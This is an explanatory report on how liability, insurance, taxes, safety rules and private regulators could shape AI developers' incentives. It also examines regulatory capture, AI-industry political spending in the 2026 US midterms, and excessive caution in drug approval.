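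Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which a few major developers would have to insure against specified catastrophes through a joint pool or an insurer they owned together. The insurer could pay for safety research that all its members would use but that each has too little reason to fund alone. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring only with their own subsidiaries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He acknowledges that cover of $20 billion would do little about the judgment-proof problem for the largest developers, because they own so much. He expects more benefit from inspections and correcting founders' overconfidence.

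Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. In 2025, general business policies probably still covered most ordinary AI accidents, such as false statements by chatbots, because they did not mention AI. As losses rose, more insurers wrote exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could use in general liability policies from January 2026.

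Existing policies also exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for any single claim. Trout therefore considers the economy "largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Exclusions leave the risk with the firm that uses AI, which may make the firm more careful. They may also stop a small firm from adopting a useful system, because one lawsuit could ruin the firm.

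### Taxes, subsidies and caps

A government can collect a tax before any accident happens, so the tax does not depend on victims winning a lawsuit or on the developer having enough assets to pay for a disaster. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity according to how much it harms others. For catastrophes too large for private insurers to cover, Trout suggests that the government could charge premiums that work like such a tax and spend the money on safety.

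In the earlier release example, with amounts in billions of dollars, a 0.05% chance of catastrophe means an expected harm to others of about 250. A tax of 250 would stop the release because the developer keeps only 20 of the 400 in benefits, even though society would gain 150 from the release. To align the developer's incentives with society's interests, the government would also have to pay the developer for the 380 in benefits that goes to others. The developer would then receive a net subsidy of about 130.

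If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5%, the expected harm to others would be 2,495, and the developer would owe a net 2,115. Overestimating the risk by a factor of ten can therefore turn the right subsidy into a prohibitive tax.

A government that does not trust its estimates could limit the quantity of a dangerous activity instead of taxing it. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed when each approach works better. Suppose the first unit of computing power is worth either 6 or 14 to developers, with equal probability, and each further unit is worth 1 less. Developers know which case they are in, but the government does not. If every unit causes 5 of harm to others, a tax of 5 per unit makes developers use 1 unit in the first case and 9 in the second, which is the right amount in both. A cap of 5 units would be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

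When these relationships are straight lines, the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of the value that the government is unsure about (16 in the example), c is how fast the value of another unit falls (1), and b is how fast the harm from another unit rises (0). The tax is therefore better than the cap by 8. If b were 3, the cap would be better by 16.

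A cap suits a danger that rises sharply beyond a known level of capability. If nobody knows where that level is, the expected harm rises more gradually with capability, and the case for a cap over a tax is weaker. A cap on computing power also becomes less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

### Making computing power dearer or cheaper

Computing power is convenient to tax because developers buy it in measurable quantities, but they also need it for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, and more safety makes a disaster less likely.

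The effect of a tax depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If performance rises by 1% and the developer does no more safety work, safety falls by θ%. Let α be the percentage by which safety rises when the developer devotes 1% more computing power to it, and β the percentage by which performance rises when the developer devotes 1% more computing power to performance. Among identical developers, a tax that makes computing power more expensive lowers the risk of disaster only if θ is greater than α/β.

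Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds against one developer's system causing a disaster are 9 to 1, which is a 10% chance of disaster. Computing power then becomes so cheap that the developer uses four times as much for both safety and performance, and performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds against disaster, but the better performance divides them by 2^θ. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 18%. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 7%, so a tax that prevented the increase in computing power would have done harm by keeping the chance at 10%. It is hard to tell which case applies because there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

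Subsidising a single developer also has unpredictable effects. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger. Subsidising a developer that fears disaster more than its rival may push the rival to cut corners on safety, and under many assumptions it is safer to subsidise the less worried developer.

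Jensen and colleagues tested these results at many chosen values but did not prove them in general. The effect of a very large subsidy also depends on their assumption that better performance is useful only for beating rivals. A developer that earned more from a better system would keep improving it after its rivals had dropped out. The public might also object if a government gave one company such a lead.

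### Sharing the winnings

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Losing the race is then less bad for a developer, because the developer may value what the winner's donations achieve.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* calculates how a pledge to share winnings affects safety in the 2016 race model. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and everyone knows it. Without a pledge, and if losers get nothing, the leader's system has a 30% chance of being safe. Now suppose each firm has pledged half its winnings to causes that every firm values at 80% as much as its own money. The gap between winning and losing falls from 100% to 56% of the winner's payoff. The leader then takes more precautions, and the chance of safety rises to 54%.

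If the prize is worth 100, the leader's expected payoff rises from 30 to 48.6 and its rival's rises from 0 to 21.6, so both would sign. But if they valued the causes at only 20% as much as their own money, the leader's expected payoff would be 21.6, less than the original 30, and it would refuse.

Each firm may prefer to let others make the pledge, so a windfall clause could be written to take effect only once every competitor had signed. But a single refusal would then keep it from taking effect, as with Anthropic's conditional promise to slow down. The winner might also become powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to enforce the promise. And the clause weakens only the incentive to win the contest, without making developers count the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else.

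### When safety rules work better than liability

A safety rule requires precautions before anyone suffers harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four criteria for choosing between such rules and liability.

| Criterion | Which it favours for catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk and the precautions | Mostly liability, because developers know their own models best |
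| Whether the firm could pay for the harm | Rules, because no developer could |
| Whether the firm might escape a lawsuit | Rules, because the cause may be hard to prove and the courts may not survive |
| Administrative costs | Unclear: there are few developers to supervise, but their models change quickly |

On balance, safety rules suit catastrophes better than liability does, but regulators' lack of knowledge could still make rules the worse choice. A regulator that does not know which precautions work may require expensive ones that achieve little. Governments may know more than developers about some dangers, such as the intentions of hostile states, and tests by outside experts can help them learn about others. Liability works better for ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's bad advice about a booking, because victims can often identify the company and the company can pay.

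Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Suppose the firm in the first example is worth 500. Under strict liability, spending 5 on the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only 2.5, so it will take the precaution only if a rule requires it. But the firm may also know of another precaution, which costs 1 and would lower the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. This would reduce its expected liability by 1.5, so liability gives the firm a reason to take the second precaution even if the regulator doesn't know about it.

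Safety rules also have a gap, because a firm that complies pays nothing for the risk that remains. If ten developers each train a model that meets the standard, the combined risk may outweigh the models' benefits.

A rule also needs a penalty large enough to affect a developer's decisions. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $35 billion, the maximum would be about $1 billion. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million for each violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer may still comply to protect its reputation, but a fine that small adds little incentive.

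### Private regulators and competition in leniency

Governments that know too little to write good rules could pay or authorise others to write them. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or more reliable methods, such as automated checks of a bank's AI systems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee.

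In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers that met a private body's higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange.

Whether it is worthwhile for the public to give up liability in return for real precautions depends on the size of the harm. Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a catastrophe if it could not pay the damages, so the public loses little by giving liability up. The public loses more in cases of fraud or break-ins, because a rich developer could have paid the victims.

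Private regulators may also attract customers by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit the regulators as well as license them. Audits based on results can identify lenient regulators when harms are frequent, but catastrophes are too rare to provide enough evidence. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient one's have a 1% chance. After ten years, the lenient regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the strict one.

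Governments would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods and their handling of near misses, which requires some of the expertise that the regulators were supposed to provide. Governments could also assign regulators to developers at random. That would remove the main reason for leniency, but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve regulation.

Each instrument fails under different conditions, so a combination can protect people where one alone would not.

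| Instrument | What it makes the developer count | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm that victims can prove, up to what the developer owns | The harm exceeds the developer's assets, or nobody is able to sue |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Part of the risk of a catastrophe too large to compensate | No smaller accident comes first, or the developer prevents only the smaller ones |
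| Compulsory insurance | Expected harm up to the policy limit, through the premium | The insurer cannot observe precautions or estimate the risk |
| Tax or subsidy | Expected harm and benefit to others, before any accident | The government misjudges the risk, or the tax also discourages safety work |
| Windfall clause | The value of a good outcome even if a rival wins | A leading developer refuses to sign or breaks its promise |
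| Safety rule | The penalty for neglecting a required precaution | The regulator does not know which precautions work, or the penalty is too small |
| Licensed private regulators | The cost of losing certification | Regulators compete in leniency and the government cannot tell |

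## How organised interests shape AI rules

A legislature or an agency has to adopt a liability law, a tax or a safety standard before it can affect developers. Firms that would have to pay for a rule follow its progress closely and argue about the wording, while most of the people it would protect never hear of it.

### Why five firms can outweigh 300 million people

Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a security rule would cost five developers $1 billion each and save 300 million people $50 each in losses from fraud and cyberattacks. The public would gain $15 billion and the developers would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having.

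Suppose also that $100 million of lobbying would lower the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That is worth $200 million to each developer, so any one of the five would gain even if it paid the full cost alone. A campaign for the rule with the same cost and an equal effect would be worth $3 billion to the public, but only $10 to each person. Someone who gave $10 would raise the rule's chance of passing so slightly that their expected benefit from the gift would be about a ten-thousandth of a cent. They would also benefit from the rule without giving anything, so almost everyone free-rides.

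Some large groups do organise. Olson argued that unions and professional bodies do so by offering members benefits that outsiders cannot get, such as insurance or a journal, and that they pay for lobbying out of the membership fees. The people who would benefit from AI safety rules have no such organisation.

Voters could punish politicians who sided with the five firms, but only if they found out. If one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the election decides whether the voter saves $50, then learning the candidates' positions is worth 0.0005 cents to that voter. Economists call the choice to stay uninformed for this reason rational ignorance, an idea that goes back to Anthony Downs in 1957. It explains less when people learn about an issue from the news without effort, or vote out of a sense of duty.

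Organised groups can also cause AI to be underused. Ball lists schools and universities, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. Suppose a rule that a lawyer must approve every AI-drafted contract would earn 100,000 lawyers $10,000 each and cost 50 million customers $40 each. The customers would lose twice as much in total as the lawyers gained, but only the lawyers would have a good reason to organise.

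### How an industry wins over its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler concluded that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as an exchange between politicians and industries. A government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and an industry can offer votes and campaign money in return. In one test, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where railways hauled freight over short distances, in direct competition with trucks. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, bases part of his case against new technology laws on Stigler's theory.

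Firms sometimes corrupt the officials who oversee them. The blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. Its staff had accepted meals, gifts and, in some cases, illegal payments from oil companies, and had approved inspection reports without proper checks.

Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favour the industry it regulates, can happen without bribery. An agency writing a rule on testing AI models has to learn which tests exist, what they cost and what they miss, and developers know the most about this. They can answer accurately and still choose which facts to stress. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described a cruder method, "information capture", in which firms send an agency so much technical material that outsiders cannot keep up.

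For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry influences American policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence on academic research and nine named information management. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be absent, weak or focused on some goals at the expense of others. These findings are expert opinions, not measurements of influence. Wei and colleagues also consider industry participation an important part of policymaking, because a regulator that refused to talk to developers would write worse rules.

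### A race between learning and lobbying

In Stigler's theory, an industry already has political power when it seeks a rule. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, considers an industry that is still acquiring that power. If policymakers knew the best rules for a new technology, they could impose them before the industry was strong enough to resist. But they can learn much of what they need to know only after people use the technology widely, and by then the industry may be able to block those rules.

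Callander describes this race in words, but it can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose each year of growth adds 10 percentage points to the chance that policymakers know the right rule and takes 10 points off the chance that they can still pass it. After two years, they have a 20% chance of knowing the rule and an 80% chance of being able to pass it, so the chance of a good rule is 16%. That chance peaks at 25% after five years, when both probabilities are 50%.

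| Growth of the industry | Growth of its political power | Best year to act | Chance of a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Full speed | 5 | 25% |
| Half speed | Half speed | 10 | 25% |
| Full speed | Half speed | 10 | 50% |

Slowing the industry does not help here, because policymakers also learn more slowly. Their chances improve only if the industry's political power grows more slowly than the industry itself.

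Callander suggests two ways to achieve this. One is for a legislature to give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, early on, before legislators know what the rules should be. Lobbyists could then no longer seek out the friendliest of several agencies. He thinks American finance might look different today if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the industry's malpractice in the 2000s. He accepts that the industry might capture such an agency.

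Governments could also stop the sources of political power from building up in the same firms. Callander lists four: the number of voters who depend on the industry, the public's sympathy for it, its money, and how its supporters are spread across electoral districts. If the firms with the most money were separate from those with many jobs and a popular message, neither group could easily dominate politics. He hopes that divided firms would also reveal more about the technology as they lobbied against one another. His work with Li makes this uncertain, because in their model more market competition makes it harder to get firms to reveal what they know about harms.

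Companies that enter a market first can lobby against later rivals for technical standards that suit their own methods. Callander expects later companies to copy those methods to avoid a political fight, which would leave other approaches unexplored. If one of those approaches were safer, early lobbying would make AI more dangerous as well as reducing competition.

Dickinson accepts much of the same theory but opposes early laws written for AI. He expects large technology companies to shape such laws, and slow procedures to keep them in force after they are out of date. He would rely on general law, such as the law of fraud, contract and compensation for harm. That works for many ordinary disputes, but not for a disaster that would leave the developer unable to pay. The disagreement over timing depends on whether it would be harder to correct a poor early rule or to regulate a powerful industry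 later. An agency with broad authority and few fixed rules could correct early mistakes more easily, but its officials would have more discretion, which lobbyists could try to influence.

### Rules that firms resist and rules that they want

An industry that can influence regulation may use that power to support stricter rules. Suppose a testing rule would cost every developer $20 million a year. An established developer with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $30 million in revenue would probably leave the market. If the start-up would otherwise have taken $40 million a year in profit from the established developer, the rule gives the established developer a net gain of $20 million a year and so a reason to support it.

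If the rule also required a three-month wait before each release, which would cost the established developer $500 million in profit, the developer would oppose the rule, though it might still ask for the tests. The public could end up with paperwork that keeps out competitors, without the delay that would have made people safer.

Firms may also support a moderate rule because they expect a harsher one if they stay out of the debate. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, mentions this motive but thinks competition is probably stronger. It reports that the price of generative AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind. Companies in such a market would profit from a rule that kept others out. Established companies have already paid for lobbying operations,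 while founders who have not yet entered the market have nobody lobbying for them.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI safety

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how such rules can attract public support. Baptists wanted American states to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, which let politicians help the bootleggers without mentioning them. The two groups did not need to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

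R Street applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf has also argued that AI safety regulation is especially prone to capture. Public fear of AI makes restrictions popular, and the technology's complexity forces lawmakers to rely on developers for advice. A company could use that advice to shape the legal categories so that most of the cost falls on other firms. The accusation that developers want a pacing agreement to form a cartel follows similar reasoning.

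A rule that benefits an established company can still reduce risk. If a testing rule keeps out one competitor, which costs customers $2 billion in higher prices, but prevents $5 billion in expected harm, it is worth having whatever the motives of the firms that asked for it. The chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on ozone-destroying gases in the 1980s, when it expected to sell substitutes, and the limits still protected the ozone layer.

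An AI rule is better judged by whether another rule would give the same protection with less harm to competition. Exempting small firms is one way to reduce that harm. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large company whose only aim was to burden start-ups would want the reverse. But an exemption would also let a small developer with a dangerous model escape the duties.

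R Street proposes leaving more of AI governance to private bodies instead, but those bodies could compete by being lenient, just as licensed private regulators could.

### What lobbying changes in a bill

Companies clearly have access to lawmakers, but it is much harder to show that they change what lawmakers do. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* says that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" class in the AI Act. The final act of 2024 did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. It set separate requirements for them, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks. OpenAI got much of what it asked for, but other companies wanted the same thing, and officials had their own reasons to regulate general-purpose models separately.

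California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very expensive AI models, provides somewhat better evidence because one company's requests can be compared with later changes to the text. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments that would, among other things, drop a planned state agency and narrow the state's powers to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature made both changes in August. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This sequence suggests that Anthropic influenced the bill, though legislators may have agreed with the criticism or responded to other critics who made it.

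OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Their lobbying may not explain the veto, because a governor has his own incentives, and Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models. The following year he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that relies more on disclosure and that Anthropic endorsed. Developers had lobbied for different outcomes, and the resulting law was weaker than Wiener's first proposal but stronger than those who opposed any state law wanted.

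Studies of many rules at once can get closer to cause and effect. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. Agencies tended to change the final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. This does not prove undue influence, because businesses may have sent more useful evidence. The study also predates the AI industry's lobbying, so it is only a guide to what to expect.

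### The money in the 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily both for and against regulating AI. They spent mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave another $25 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) takes these figures from federal filings. The rival group Public First wants stronger safeguards. A related group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic,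 according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred its donation from being spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

Reports of what Leading the Future raised differ because they count different things. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million. The larger figure covers the whole network, which includes a nonprofit that need not name its donors. NDTV Profit's figure of $140 million counts money committed, which donors do not always pay. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after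 OpenAI employees objected.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total.

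Both networks then cut back. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It had spent $27.4 million in the primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The published totals differ because they cover different things.

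| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries | Sledge, 29 October |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | UA.News, after the election |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future, general election up to 26 October | Sataua, 4 November |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, whole general election | Stan, 5 November |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua and Stan |
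| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, midterms as a whole | NDTV Profit, after the election |
| More than $63 million | Public First, midterms as a whole, by its own count | NDTV Profit, after the election |

The last two amounts add up to $117 million, well above the $79 million for all AI super PACs. This is partly because the $79 million covers only Congress, while Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. The rest of the gap may include issue advertising and transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to a group supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress, but neither network's total comes with a full breakdown. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) also reports that Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure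 rules.

### What the results can and cannot show

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won, with two races still undecided, when NDTV Profit counted them. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that its spending was more effective, because it chose many candidates who were almost certain to win. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance each and eight with a 40% chance each would expect about 41 winners even if its money had no effect.

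Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. In South Carolina, American Mission, which is part of the network, and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", beat her by 51.1% to 46.7%. Republicans whom the network supported in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

It was a bad year for Republicans in general, so these defeats do not show that AI money hurt the candidates. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes strong national headwinds against the party. Public First also backed Republicans who lost, including Scott Singer in Florida, on whom it spent $857,000. Being Republican explains these defeats at least as well as support from either network does.

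Spending across all issues is no easier to interpret. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) finds that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 decided general-election races with two candidates, or 69%. Yet only 44% of the money backed winners, since some of the largest sums went to candidates who lost. Donors also prefer likely winners and spend most in close races. Estimating the money's effect would require similar races in which groups spent different amounts for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances.

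The Bores primary doesn't settle the matter either. The network that spent less on AI grounds got the result it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It may still have frightened other politicians, and a count of wins and losses wouldn't include a legislator who quietly dropped an AI bill after watching the race.

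Exit polls show that voters were uneasy about AI, but they are weak evidence that the issue decided the election. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a new data centre in their own community. Most Republicans opposed one too, and many of them still voted Republican.

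When voters could name as many major factors as they liked, about nine in ten named government corruption, and a similar share named the cost of living. When they had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Many people clearly cared about AI, though more cared about other issues.

### When the public notices and the industry splits

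Olson's theory fits the sources of the money well. A few investors and executives had enough at stake to give $25 million each, while the general public paid for no campaign of comparable size. Even the side that called for stricter rules relied heavily on money from an AI company.

The theory also helps explain why data centres provoked more organised opposition than the risk of catastrophe did. The burdens of a data centre fall on one town, where people can see the building, worry about their electricity bills and meet their neighbours at a council hearing. People facing a small risk shared by everyone on Earth have no such local meeting where they can organise. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

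Olson's theory is less useful once an issue is in the news every day. Voters then learn about it without effort, and politicians can win votes by organising people who would never have organised themselves. Manny Rutinel, who supports state AI laws in Colorado, made those laws central to his successful campaign for Congress. The AI industry gained money in 2026 but lost public sympathy. In a syndicated story that NDTV Profit republished, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and wants this to be true, but Callander's list of political resources gives the same reason to expect it.

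Division within the industry also mattered. If all five developers in the first example opposed the security rule, it would have almost no organised support. If one of them expected to gain from the rule, or believed in it, that company could pay for the campaign that 300 million people had failed to fund. The public would hear both sides only on questions where developers disagreed. Both networks promote AI, so neither had much reason to finance opposition to the technology itself.

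Even a winning candidate may not vote as a donor hopes. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries in the congressional races, called for federal guardrails. Leading the Future may have gained access to both men without changing their positions.

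Access is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A federal bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents of a new safety rule would need only 41 senators to block it. But the national standard that Leading the Future wants would also need 60 votes, so supporters of state laws could block it the same way to protect existing rules in California and New York.

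## Why regulators and elected officials may over-restrict or under-prepare

Officials can make poor decisions about AI even when no one lobbies them. They act as agents for the public, which judges them mainly by the mistakes it can see. An official who approves a product that kills people will have to face the victims' families, but if an official delays a product that would have saved people, those who die will usually never know it could have helped them.

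Suppose a new drug has an 80% chance of working and saving 1,000 lives, and a 20% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it would save 700 lives on average (800 − 100). But suppose the official deciding on it gets full blame for deaths the drug causes and only a tenth of the blame for deaths it could have prevented. Approval then carries expected blame for 100 deaths and rejection for 80, so the official rejects the drug. If patients' groups publicised enough cases to raise that share to a fifth, rejection would carry blame for 160 deaths and the official would approve it.

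Officials can be too lenient for the same reason. A welfare office that buys an AI system to detect fraud can announce the savings immediately. The people whose payments it wrongly stops are scattered, and many can't tell that software made the mistake.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

Drug approval is the best-studied example of excessive caution. In the early 1960s, European mothers who had taken thalidomide gave birth to deformed babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Congress nevertheless tightened the law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had to decide within 180 days.

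Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how the 1962 drug amendments affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether the number would have fallen without the law, Peltzman built a model that predicted it from past prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model fitted the years up to 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

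The law saved patients some money on ineffective drugs, but Peltzman found that they lost far more by going without effective ones. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

The model rests on only 15 years of data, and the FDA argued that the industry was running out of discoveries. But the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, which counts against that explanation. Peltzman's cost estimate also leaves out drug safety, so it doesn't include any deaths the law prevented. It is also weak evidence about officials' motives, because even an agency with no fear of blame would have approved fewer drugs under a stricter law.

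Regulators can move quickly when delay has visible victims. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of the same trade-off, finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Newspapers were reporting COVID-19 deaths every day at the time. Visibility may not fully explain the quick approval, because governments also spent heavily to speed up the vaccines.

### Whether approval standards are too strict

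A drug trial can mislead regulators into approving a drug that does not work or rejecting one that does. The usual standard limits the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what that limit should be for drugs treating 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

They measure harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug does 0.07 of harm to each patient, an estimate based on the side effects of medical treatment in general. The harm to each patient from rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths and disability among people who have it. If q is the probability that the drug works, the expected harm is 0.07 × (1 − q) from approval and severity × q from rejection. Approval is therefore better when q is above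 0.07/(0.07 + severity).

| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that the drug works is above | Best limit on approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.25% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 64% | 1.1% |

The best limit is looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The FDA is therefore too strict about drugs for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient about some others.

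A standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be best only for a disease milder than any of the 25 diseases studied. Using such a trial means treating the approval of a useless drug as about three times as bad as the rejection of an effective one. Officials who fear visible mistakes would probably weigh the errors this way, but habit may also explain it. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that medicine took the usual error limits from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

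The calculation assumes that half of the drugs in trials work. If only one in five did, the best limit for pancreatic cancer would be about 14% in a trial of the same size, still far above 2.5%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a looser limit might encourage companies to test weaker drugs.

Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the FDA now offers guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, 16 years after it did so for medical devices. These methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. Officials still have to decide how high that chance must be, and they could choose a threshold as cautious as the old standard.

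### Deadlines that make delay visible

A deadline can counter excessive caution because anyone can see when an agency misses it. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA target times for its decisions and let it charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) finds that approvals then piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved at the last minute were more likely to need safety warnings or leave the market later.

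An earlier study by Carpenter covered 313 drugs. Of the 97 that the FDA approved within two months of the deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA disputed the analysis, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported. The drugs that took longest may have been the most difficult to review. Carpenter himself said that nobody could point to a particular drug and show that two more months would have made a difference.

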